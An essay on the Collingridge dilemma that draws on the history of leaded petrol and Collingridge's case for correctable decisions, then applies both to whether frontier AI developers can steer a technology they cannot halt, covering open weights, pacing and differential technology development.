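# The Collingridge dilemma: can developers steer a technology they cannot halt?

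## The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote on page 19, people can still control it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that scholars of innovation constantly cite it but rarely engage with the arguments around it.

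The passage joins two difficulties with different causes. The knowledge problem is that people can find out little about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. A young technology has few users and an unsettled design, and most of its effects have not happened yet. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they appear only once people have turned the technology into products, used them widely and made them part of economic and social life. Careful research helps only to a degree, because researchers studying a hundred users cannot observe what a hundred million will do. Anyone who wants to restrict the technology at this stage has to argue from suspected harms, usually against promoters who can point to existing benefits.

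The power problem is that a technology is hard to change once its effects are visible. By then factories, machines, habits and livelihoods depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. The people who own the factories and machines also have a reason to resist change, and often the money to do it well. Better information does not remove either obstacle.

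### Lead in petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors had a new engine that knocked because the fuel ignited too soon. The company's chemists discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead cured the knock, and leaded petrol went on sale early in 1923. The following year General Motors, the chemical firm DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the three companies kept the word "lead" out of the new company's name and advertising.

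Physicians had known since Roman times that lead was a poison, but nobody had established whether the thin dust from exhaust pipes would harm people in the street. A chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that it might. The Surgeon General asked General Motors, and Thomas Midgley, its chief chemist, replied that the company had no experimental data but felt sure that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. In the autumn of 1924, five workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died of lead poisoning within days of one another, and another 35 developed severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other plants.

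The makers withdrew the additive on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference for later that month. (*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) dates it to 20 May; Needleman and Gee give 24 May, a Sunday.) Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". A committee of experts then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might reveal harm and urged further research at public expense. The Public Health Service declined to fund any, and sales resumed in June.

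Change was easy in 1925 because leaded petrol was already off the market and a single corporation owned the patents. Engineers also knew of a substitute. In 1921 Midgley had driven to a meeting on petrol blended with 30 percent alcohol and praised the results, though he put the price of alcohol at two dollars a gallon. The case does not perfectly fit the knowledge problem, since critics had identified the danger and even predicted that it would develop gradually. They lacked proof, and the outcome depended on which side had to provide it.

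General Motors hired Robert Kehoe, a physician from Cincinnati, in May 1924 to investigate the hazards at its plants. At the conference, he promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should give up such a useful material on the basis of opinion. Nriagu calls this the "show me the data" paradigm. The harm from a slow poison takes decades to appear, and under Kehoe's rule sales continue in the meantime.

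Kehoe also became the main supplier of the data. The lead industry built his laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Needleman and Gee write that for some forty years, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded every study of the additive.

Kehoe's central argument was that lead in the body is natural. He compared workers who handled the additive with men in other jobs at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that its presence could not mean much. Critics objected that the second group had breathed the same fumes. Kehoe accepted this, went to a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead in the villagers too, and drew the same conclusion. He also claimed that air was safe up to about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre and that young children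 did not develop lead poisoning below 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe's whole argument in 1965. He estimated that air held about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre before industry, against more than 1 in the cities of his day, a roughly 2,000-fold rise. Industry had already contaminated the people Kehoe called "normal". The journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, and he recommended publishing it so that others could refute it, but they could not. In the 1960s, American health authorities defined an elevated lead level in children as 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood. By the early 1990s they had cut the figure to 10, roughly an eighth of Kehoe's limit.

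Collingridge's discussion of biased expertise includes what Genus and Stirling call the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field and an erroneous threshold becomes its standard. This suggests that the two halves of the dilemma are less separate than the definitions imply, because a company with a stake in a technology can use its money to prolong the ignorance that protects it.

Meanwhile the additive spread, and by the mid-1930s at least 70 percent of American petrol contained it. Estimates of peak American use, in the 1970s, range from 200,000 tonnes of lead a year (one of the figures in Needleman and Gee) to 270,000 tons or more (Nriagu). Refiners relied on lead as a cheap way to raise octane, the measure of a fuel's resistance to knock. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), an analysis for the US Environmental Protection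 Agency (EPA), found that every alternative cost more at the margin. Lead was also physically entrenched, because some engines had come to need it. According to *Air Pollution* (1986), a fact sheet from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the EPA concluded that engines designed for leaded petrol required 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead per gallon to avoid damage.

The catalytic converter was the first thing to weaken lead's position. General Motors had sold Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit converters to new cars to meet the Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter. The EPA also wanted a separate limit on health grounds, in case someone found a substitute for platinum, and in December 1973 it issued rules for a gradual reduction. An industry advertisement that month likened removing lead to pouring away a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated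 the loss at 30,000. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, then lost on appeal in 1976. EPA (1985) admitted that lead use was well above its forecasts, partly because 16 percent of the vehicles that required unleaded petrol were running on leaded, and cut the limit from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.10 from January 1986. The United States completed the phase-out in 1995, seventy years after the conference.

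The expense of removing lead from petrol was less striking than the other difficulties. Refiners did pay more to make unleaded petrol, but EPA expected the 1985 rule to save about $6 billion by 1992 in car maintenance, pollution and medical care, and EPA (2018) credits the stricter standard with a $6.7 billion increase in net benefits. These figures call for some caution because EPA was assessing its own rule, but evidence from Germany also suggests that the expense was small. Needleman and Gee include an account by German researchers who judged the economic cost of their country's limits insignificant and found that the interests behind the estimates made at the time had badly inflated them.

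Collingridge's word "slow" fits the history of leaded petrol better than his word "costly", because the delay did more harm than the expense. Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985, and much of what settled in the soil is still there. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000.

### Timing and power

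Collingridge claims that late control is costly and slow, not that it is impossible, although the dilemma is easily read as saying that developers are first too early to know and then too late to act. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* reproduces another formulation: "when the need for change is apparent, change has become expensive". Governments could have removed lead from petrol in 1926, with less evidence but far less difficulty than when they did so decades later, by which time the evidence was excellent. Some control was available throughout that period, but it became harder as the years passed.

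The terms also depended on who stood to lose. In 1971 Germany and the United Kingdom both decided to reduce lead in petrol, on scientific advice and without much public pressure. Germany lowered its limit to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, on schedule. The British government planned to reach 0.4 by 1976 but then postponed it. Ignorance does not explain the difference between the two countries very well. Needleman and Gee relay the suggestion that it had something to do with Europe's largest lead-additive factory, which was in Britain.

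Collingridge evidently thought control was possible, since much of his book would otherwise have had no purpose. Genus and Stirling list his proposals for overcoming the obstacles, which include keeping several technical options open and favouring corrigible decisions, those whose mistakes people can find and correct quickly and cheaply.

### "We can't stop the bus"

In April 2025, the AI developer Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He argued that the forces driving AI progress are too powerful to stop, but that people can change the order in which developers build things, the applications they choose, and the details of how they release them to society.

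Amodei runs Anthropic, which in late 2026 is one of the main frontier developers, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. These three compete for the same customers and researchers, and each can see roughly what the others have released.

Both halves of the dilemma apply to the models that developers make. One half concerns knowledge, and Amodei concedes that developers do not understand why their models do what they do. They train a model on data instead of writing it line by line like an ordinary program, and the result is billions of numbers whose workings nobody designed. Interpretability, the research field in his title, is the attempt to understand those numbers. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, and he guessed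 that even a small model might contain a billion.

Amodei wrote in the essay that AI had grown in a decade from a tiny academic field into perhaps the most important economic and geopolitical issue in the world. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. These forecasts came from an executive with a company to promote. If they are even roughly right, the gap that took half a century to open with lead could open with AI within a few years, and the technology could reach full strength before anyone has the tools to inspect it.

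Amodei's claim is in one respect stronger than Collingridge's. Collingridge held that late control is expensive, while Amodei holds that stopping is impossible but steering is not. There is some reason to be wary when a producer says this. At the 1925 conference, Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation told physicians that the continued development of motor fuels was essential to civilisation and that leaded petrol was an apparent gift of God, although other industrial countries were routinely using alcohol blends at the time. But Ethyl owned the patents, and the additive's makers could take it off the market in a day. No frontier AI developer is in that position, because if Anthropic stopped training models tomorrow, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be training theirs.

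That last fact supports the first half of Amodei's sentence, that one company cannot stop the technology, but casts doubt on the second, that it can steer it. If rivals prevent a company from stopping the technology, they may also prevent it from steering. The answer depends partly on whether steering means more than making the same product behave better. It also depends on whether one developer's change lasts once competitors respond, or whether they simply supply what it held back. Some of this can be checked against the record, because these companies have already faced choices in which restraint meant giving something up.

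## Collingridge's remedy: decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge advised people making decisions about a young technology to choose options whose mistakes are easy to find and undo. He did not think better forecasting would resolve the dilemma, because these people will sometimes be wrong and no amount of study would let them know beforehand when. This matters for developers who say they can steer a technology, because steering requires them to notice a mistake while they can still reverse it.

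### What makes a decision correctable

Collingridge's central term is corrigibility, which he applies to decisions. (AI researchers use the same word for a separate idea, a system's acceptance of correction.) Marvin Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) quotes the full definition, which requires that a mistake can be found and repaired quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake itself imposes "only small costs". Because finding an error matters as much as undoing it, Collingridge put great weight on monitoring. He meant continuous scrutiny of a decision's real consequences "with the aim of finding error", which excludes watching a product only to confirm that it works.

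Controllability applies to systems, which Collingridge pictured as steered by a controller through unpredictable surroundings. The controller adjusts a few variables that each take time to have an effect. The system is easy to control if the controller can respond to an error quickly and loses little in the meantime. Genus and Stirling read the term more broadly, as society's ability to change the whole direction of a technology promptly and at a bearable cost. For example, a carmaker's choice of brake is corrigible if the carmaker can recall faulty ones, while reducing the number of cars in a city is a problem of controllability.

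A decision is more flexible when it leaves more alternatives open. An electricity company with many small generators can replace them one at a time with something different, which a company with two giant power stations cannot do. But the company with small generators gives up the economies of scale that large stations bring. Insensitivity to error is high when people can quickly find and remedy a wrong choice and the mistake would "make little difference to the final pay-off".

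Collingridge defines control cost as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, but he does not use the term quite consistently. By that definition, which Genus and Stirling take from page 33 of the 1980 book, an easily corrected decision has a low control cost. Five pages later, in a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge writes that corrigibility usually has to be "paid for by high control costs". There he probably means the cost of keeping decisions correctable, through measures such as spare capacity, smaller units and staff to look for errors. People pay for these in advance, whether or not anything goes wrong. The term "control cost" is better kept for the cost of the remedy itself.

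### A worked example

Suppose a company must choose between two designs. Design A earns 100 if the company has judged correctly and loses 80 if it has not. Design B earns 90 if the company is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. By choosing B, the company earns 10 less if it is right and loses 70 less if it is wrong.

Let *p* be the chance of error. On average A yields 100(1 − *p*) − 80*p*, which is 100 − 180*p*, and B yields 90(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is 90 − 100*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10/80, or 12.5 percent, and B is better when *p* is higher.

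Anyone who knew *p* could compare it with 12.5 percent and would not need Collingridge's rule. He thought that in the early days of a technology nobody knows *p* or can even list everything that might go wrong. Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Collingridge said that developers of new technologies decide under ignorance. He rejected Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty as probabilities, because he thought they disguised ignorance as knowledge. He wanted a rule that relied only on what people could inspect. In *Critical Decision Making* (1982), which Croy also quotes, he claimed that people can judge a system's flexibility "from the system itself", without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. When developers did not know even the control cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a company that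 abandons such an option loses little money.

If the chance of error is 5 percent, A yields 91 on average and B only 85, so a company that always picks the correctable design will sometimes earn less than it could have. How much its ignorance of the odds matters depends on how much less B yields than A when the decision is right. If B yielded 99 in that case, it would be the better choice at any chance of error above about 1.4 percent, and hardly anyone developing a new technology could claim to be sure that the chance was lower. If B yielded only 50, the threshold would rise to about 42 percent, and the company would need some idea of the odds.

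A company can also calculate how far it could misjudge those odds before a design loses money on average. Design A does so once the chance of error exceeds 56 percent, and B once it exceeds 90 percent. *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?* draws similar advice from mathematical decision theory for problems too uncertain to model. It recommends preparing for more surprises than one intuitively expects, giving priority to outcomes that one can still steer, and keeping "sufficiently many" options, a more modest goal than keeping as many as possible.

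### What gets in the way

Entrenchment is the obstacle most readers of Collingridge know. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. Collingridge identified several other obstacles, some of which take effect before a technology has spread very far.

Scale is one thing that makes a decision hard to correct. Collingridge examined high-rise blocks assembled from factory-made parts, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He looked at how long each took to build, how large its units were, how much capital it needed and how far it depended on specialised infrastructure. When a project has a long lead time, the builders have spent most of the money before anyone can learn that it was a mistake. Large units make it hard to try something out on a small scale. Such projects may well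 be cheap to run once they exist, but they are slow and expensive to correct.

The hedging circle is a less obvious obstacle, which Collingridge explained with energy forecasts. Planners fear a shortage, so they assume generous growth in demand. Large power stations are the main way they know to supply power, so they order more of them. When the stations open, consumers adjust to having more electricity, and demand rises. The rise seems to confirm the forecast, and the planners repeat the process. Energy efficiency and small local generators look riskier throughout, because the planners consider the consequences of having too little power but neglect those of building too much.

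An optimistic forecast does not always create the demand needed to justify it. According to a reader's comment on *EPR problems* (2022), an article on the energy blog Watt-Logic, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board had too much capacity in the 1970s and 1980s because it had built to match the Treasury's optimistic forecasts of economic growth. A blog comment is thin evidence, but if it is right, the surplus made the error visible only after the board had built the stations.

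The economist John Kay argues that energy planners should give up forecasts and develop as many uncorrelated options as possible, so that they would not all fail for the same reason. He cites Stanley Jevons as a cautionary example. Jevons's exhaustive 1865 study concluded that Britain would be unable to meet its future coal needs, and William Gladstone, then chancellor, devoted much of a Budget speech to the study.

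According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that competition between firms, countries or blocs of countries could reduce the number of options and weaken influential people's ability to think critically, even though rivals have a reason to try different things. This happens when a technology has become so much a part of how everyone imagines the future that rivals compete only to improve it, and nobody pays to find out whether an alternative would be better.

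Ten companies building the same kind of product are, in Kay's terms, ten highly correlated options. If they all make the same mistake, it is harder to correct because no developed alternative exists when it comes to light. The people best placed to notice the mistake may also be slow to do so, because they have spent years comparing themselves with competitors who share it and can easily assume it is unavoidable.

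In Collingridge's account, competitors could all be careful and still be perfecting the wrong thing. His complaint differs from the more familiar one, examined in formal models of races, that rivals neglect safety to win. An AI company whose large models are somewhat safer than its rivals' has therefore not widened the range of options, although it may have found safety methods that the others can copy.

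Competition between states can also narrow the options, though it is hard to separate from disagreement. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy when nuclear weapons were new. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The post gives more weight to disagreement about how serious the threat was than to rivalry.

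The remaining obstacle Collingridge identified is the dogmatism of experts. He thought that experts tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and that they served the large organisations and governments that commissioned their work. Dogmatism thrives where scrutiny is light or not independent, where one side can afford more experts, where a few people dominate a field, as Kehoe did with lead, or where official secrecy shields important facts from criticism. Collingridge expected experts to disagree, did not ask them to be neutral, and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates.

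### Objections

Croy agrees that corrigibility matters but argues that Collingridge destroyed his own case for it by giving up on prediction. A developer cannot spend its whole budget on finding and fixing errors, so it has to estimate what the errors would cost before deciding how much to spend. Collingridge's favourite example was the motor car, whose effects nobody could foresee in 1908. Croy replies that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution either. People know least about the price of flexibility early in a technology's development, which is when it is best to buy it.

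He adds that future mistakes may be rare or trivial, in which case whatever was given up for flexibility is wasted. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and their number is always practically infinite, so counting them is not enough. One has to judge how many good options remain, which again takes foresight. And when a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be reasonable.

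These objections are strong against a rule that people should always choose the most correctable option. They are weaker against the claim that people can judge corrigibility without a forecast, because part of it is often visible in advance. An engineer who cannot predict what harm a dam will do can still know that removing it would take years. Croy is right that the size of the premium worth paying depends on the harm, and the worked example supports this, but when the premium is small, even a very rough idea of the harm may be enough to decide whether to pay it.

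Croy proposes a more modest version of the remedy. Developers usually know something about the future, if not much, and they know more about some new technologies than others. The effects of an electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of a petrol car were in 1908. When developers know little, he recommends that they pursue a diverse set of options and make sure that some of them are corrigible. This suits technologies whose failures stay contained. It offers less protection where a single option can do widespread harm, since having a safer alternative would not contain the damage.

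Nuclear power raises a different difficulty. Collingridge regarded it as the clearest case of his dilemma, and it has nearly every feature he warned against, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it among the successes of risk management. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and is projected to cause roughly 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. Operators of nuclear plants could not predict every failure or cheaply reverse the decision to build, so they relied on layers of redundant protection. It helped that there were few plants, technically competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict controls.

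So precaution can sometimes substitute for corrigibility. But the comparison does not resolve Collingridge's worry, because a safe power station can still be an expensive mistake that its owners are stuck with. The article also concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are rare, and that the disposal of high-level waste and the diversion of material for weapons remain serious risks.

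Liebert and Schmidt question three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. The first is that a technology passes from an early stage to a late one, although Collingridge is not very specific about what either word means. The second is that the knowledge people need is factual knowledge of consequences. The third is that whoever controls the technology stands outside it, as an engineer stands outside a machine tool. Liebert and Schmidt argue that practical purposes drive research today so strongly that people can debate its intentions and potential from the start, even when they cannot predict its effects. They also argue that researchers themselves help shape research. *Technology and the future* describes the method they propose, prospective technology assessment, which examines new fields of knowledge in their very early phases.

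All three points apply to AI. A developer's existing products may be deeply embedded in its customers' work while its next model is still a plan, so the technology is at an early and a late stage at the same time. The developers are also insiders with more control over design than any regulator has, which helps the case for steering. But a stated intention is a poor substitute for knowledge of effects. Leaded petrol did great harm, though its makers sincerely intended to stop engines knocking. Collingridge had already answered a critic who accused him of separating technology from society, writing in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well".

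Liebert and Schmidt also warn that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop people from developing new technologies. They have a point if the criteria are read strictly, since any powerful technology creates some dependence. The criteria are more useful for comparing options than as a test that every option must pass. In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann objects to any search for a solution, because it treats the future as something people can design. That seems a fairer criticism of those who promise to overcome the dilemma than of Collingridge, who expected people to get the future wrong.

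Genus and Stirling ask who gets to correct a decision. Collingridge wanted small, gradual decisions and thought that learning by trial and error required "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". But he did not say how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, or how people with little power could make others listen to them. A decision that is easy to reverse may still stand for years because the people it harms have no say. Genus and Stirling also doubt that gradual change suits problems like climate change, which seem to call for fast and sweeping action. They suggest in Collingridge's defense that many small changes can add up to a large one, but admit that the tension remains.

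### Open weights and hosted models

A trained AI model is made up of billions of numbers called weights. A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it. Or it can host the model, keeping the weights on computers it controls and letting customers send requests over the internet.

If somebody finds a way, three months after release, to get detailed help from the model in making a dangerous pathogen, a developer that hosts the model can block such requests, retrain it or withdraw it. A developer that has published the weights can delete its own copy and offer a corrected version, but it cannot reach the copies that others have already downloaded. The people most interested in the flaw have the least reason to replace theirs. Croy's objection has little force here, because the developer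 can know before release, without forecasting anything, that it will be unable to correct downloaded copies.

A decision to host a model is easier to correct than a decision to publish its weights, because the developer can withdraw a hosted model. But withdrawal does not undo harm the model has already done, and if a thief copies the weights, the developer is in much the same position as if it had published them. Hosting also makes some mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers can examine the internals of a published model, but they usually see only a hosted model's answers unless the developer gives them more access. Collingridge's definition covers both finding errors and removing them, and publishing weights makes some errors easier to find but makes removing errors much harder.

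Published models are also more flexible than hosted ones. A hospital that runs a published model on its own machines can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its prices, and hundreds of organisations can adapt the model in ways its developer never considered. If everyone relies on three or four hosted models, a handful of companies decide what counts as an error and when to correct it, which is what worries Genus and Stirling. Collingridge described making correctable decisions and keeping options open as equivalent. Here they conflict, because publishing a model gives users more options but permanently removes the developer's option to withdraw it.

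The strongest reason to host the most capable models is that a developer can host first and publish later, but cannot do the reverse. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, has published a proposal for building reversible elements into an innovation from the start, so that people can take it back if it proves useless or harmful. Hosting is a simple way to do that. The argument is much weaker for a small model that adds little to what people can already download. If publishing it proved a mistake, the harm would be slight, and hosting it instead could easily do more harm by limiting research and increasing dependence on one supplier.

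Hosted models become harder to withdraw as customers rely on them more. A firm that has built its accounts department around one model will need time to test a replacement, and it may have dismissed the people who used to do the work. Croy considered a version of this problem in 1996, when he compared educational programs that made decisions for teachers with programs that only gave teachers information. He judged the second kind easier to correct because an adaptable human stayed in charge, on the condition that computers did not yet rival people in judgement and learning. That condition is much less certain to hold now, but keeping people who can do the job when the system fails is an advantage whether or not it holds.

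Large data centres make correction even harder. They take a long time and a great deal of capital to build, and they need specialised chips and enormous supplies of electricity, so they have all the signs of scale that Collingridge looked for. A developer can fairly freely replace one model with another, because the same chips can run many different models, but it still needs a model to sell. A hedging circle could form here as well. A developer that has built for a high forecast of demand has good reason to cut prices and find new uses until its machines are busy, and the resulting demand will look like proof that it needed them.

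A technology is also easier to correct when there are few places to intervene. Only a few companies train and host the most capable models, and a similar concentration helped nuclear plant operators build in precaution despite their limited knowledge. Developers lose this advantage when they publish a model's weights. Even if they keep the weights private, they may not use it, because withdrawing a model that works well for most customers means losing revenue and perhaps losing those customers to a competitor.

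## How steering differs from stopping

When a company withdraws a harmful feature from its model, the effect on the technology as a whole depends on where its customers go and how its rivals respond. Suppose a million people use the feature and 900,000 of them switch to rivals that still offer it. The number of users has fallen by 100,000, not the million the company might claim. If the rivals' versions are cruder, the total harm may even rise. But if two larger rivals notice the decision and drop the feature too, it affects far more people than the company's own customers.

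A developer steers a technology only if its choice moves the final outcome in the intended direction, after rivals have responded. A developer that makes its own model safer has influenced a product, but it has steered the technology only if some of the safety gain remains after rivals respond.

This test is demanding because it compares the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic's founders hoped to leave the world in less danger from AI than it would have faced without the company. That is a claim to steer in the full sense, and it is much harder to establish than the claim that Anthropic's own models are safe. Amodei also concedes that a company at the front of the field accelerates it, and the comparison should include the harm from that acceleration.

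The word "final" matters too, because a delay alone is not steering. If a developer holds back a model for six months and neither the model nor the world changes in that time, it has only delayed the release. It has steered if somebody used the six months to do something that would not otherwise have been done, such as building a defence against an attack that the model makes easier.

### The range of options

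Developers and governments have several options short of ending a technology, and they differ in how much one company can achieve without anyone else's agreement.

| Option | What changes | What one company can do alone | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | Whether anyone builds the technology | End its own work, but not its rivals' | Yes, while the knowledge and equipment survive |
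| Pause until a condition is met | When work resumes, and on what evidence | Pause for as long as it can bear to lose ground | Yes, though the lost ground may not come back |
| Pace | How fast capabilities grow | Slow its own progress | Yes, at any time |
| Change the sequence | Which technologies arrive first | Fund protective research without permission | Rarely, since discoveries stay discovered |
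| Change the design | How a model works and what safeguards it has | Redesign any model it trains | Yes in the next model, less easily in one that customers depend on |
| Restrict deployment | Who can use a model, and for what | Set the terms for any model it hosts | Yes, but tightening access after a wide release is hard |

Stopping development is less drastic than people tend to imagine. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could go on using ChatGPT or Claude as before. Restricting deployment, by contrast, would affect those products directly.

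Pausing and pacing are also easy to confuse. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth takes "pause" to mean stepping on the brakes, and "pace" to mean not strapping a rocket engine to a car that is already doing 65 miles an hour. Amodei (2026) likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

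Holding back is generally easier to reverse than going ahead, because a developer that has waited can still proceed later. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), models this asymmetry. In each period a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. Scaling up helps society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is bad. The firm learns which it is by doing, since scaling up reveals effects, and by waiting, since some effects take time to appear at any scale. Learning by doing risks locking in a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

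The firm takes more risk than society would like, because it collects too much of the gain or bears too little of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple rule gives the regulator the best possible worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out the path it would choose itself, given what it knows, forbids the firm to go beyond that path at any date, and charges nothing below the limit. The firm will go slower only when it has found a reason to wait, and since the firm accepts more risk than society does, society would want to wait too. The limit moves as the regulator learns, and it can stay flat for a while, which amounts to a pause.

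This is a good argument for pacing, but the model contains only one firm and a regulator that it obeys, so no rival can overtake the firm if it slows down. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

### Changing the order

The main theory of steering technologies by changing the order in which they arrive is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted it for research funders, regulators and companies. They argue that it may be useful to delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and to bring forward those that reduce it. Their co-author Anders Sandberg states the principle in *Differential Technology Development* as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies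 by affecting their relative timing."

Some protective technologies modify the dangerous one, as carbon capture modifies a coal-fired power station. Others replace it, as solar panels can replace coal, or defend against it without altering it. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the codes now in use, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to introduce codes that would resist one. The new codes would protect data without anyone having to stop the quantum computer, provided they are in use before it is built.

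People are exposed to a dangerous capability from the time it arrives until protection against it is ready, so bringing the protection forward by two years helps as much as delaying the capability by two. The forecasts in Amodei's 2025 essay imply that extremely powerful AI could arrive three to nine years before reliable interpretability. He hoped that an American lead over China of one or two years might make the difference. That lead alone would not have closed the gap, but Anthropic had also set itself a much earlier target of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

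Speeding up protective technologies has a practical advantage over delaying dangerous ones, because it does not require everyone to agree. Suppose fifty laboratories could each release a harmful technology, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse, and he notes that the same effect is beneficial when the technology is protective, since only one of fifty funders needs to be willing.

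The approach may also suffer less than a ban from bad timing. Sandbrink and colleagues write in *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, a summary of their paper, that it can still be useful late in the spread of some harmful technologies. The catalytic converter supports their claim, since it began to displace leaded petrol about half a century after that fuel went on sale.

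AI is a harder case for differential development. Sandberg expects this approach to work best when a protective technology acts directly on a problem and has foreseeable effects. He thinks it is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose uses are unpredictable and mix good with harm. Yet he thinks its application to AI is very clear, because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. Developers who know that safety methods should come first still have to work out which research will achieve that order.

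The main objection is that safety research and capability research are hard to separate. Researchers usually count interpretability as safety work, but Amodei observed in 2025 that opacity keeps AI models out of many high-stakes financial uses, and out of mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. A developer that can explain its model can sell it to more banks and spend the revenue on training the next one. Teaching a model to follow instructions also makes it both safer and more useful.

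Steering can still work when the same research advances both protection and a dangerous capability. If the research brings protection forward by twelve months and the capability forward by three, people are exposed for nine months less, though reversing those figures would expose them for nine months more. Nobody has a good way to measure the real figures, and a company has an obvious motive to choose research that improves its products and call it safety. Amodei was open about this motive, writing that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage and that competitors who disliked the idea should invest in it too. If they did so because of Anthropic, it would have steered the technology, because their investment would have added to the effect of its own.

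A general slowdown does not change the order in which technologies arrive, and it may make matters worse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a model in which large organisations have the latest technology and small ones lag behind. If the threat comes from small organisations, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + *g*)^*T*, where *g* is the yearly growth of science and *T* is the lag in years. With a ten-year lag, that factor is 1.63 when science grows by 5 percent a year and 1.22 when it grows by 2 percent, because the same lag leaves attackers less far behind when science grows more slowly.

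In this model, speed has no benefit if AI gives small organisations everything that large ones have. The model also does not fit a danger from the leading developers' own systems, the danger that prompted Amodei to call for a slowdown. It is a better argument against slowing science as a whole than against pacing a few frontier models.

### Who is unable to halt?

Amodei claims that nobody can stop AI. A single company almost certainly can't, because its rivals would carry on, but it is less certain that larger groups can't.

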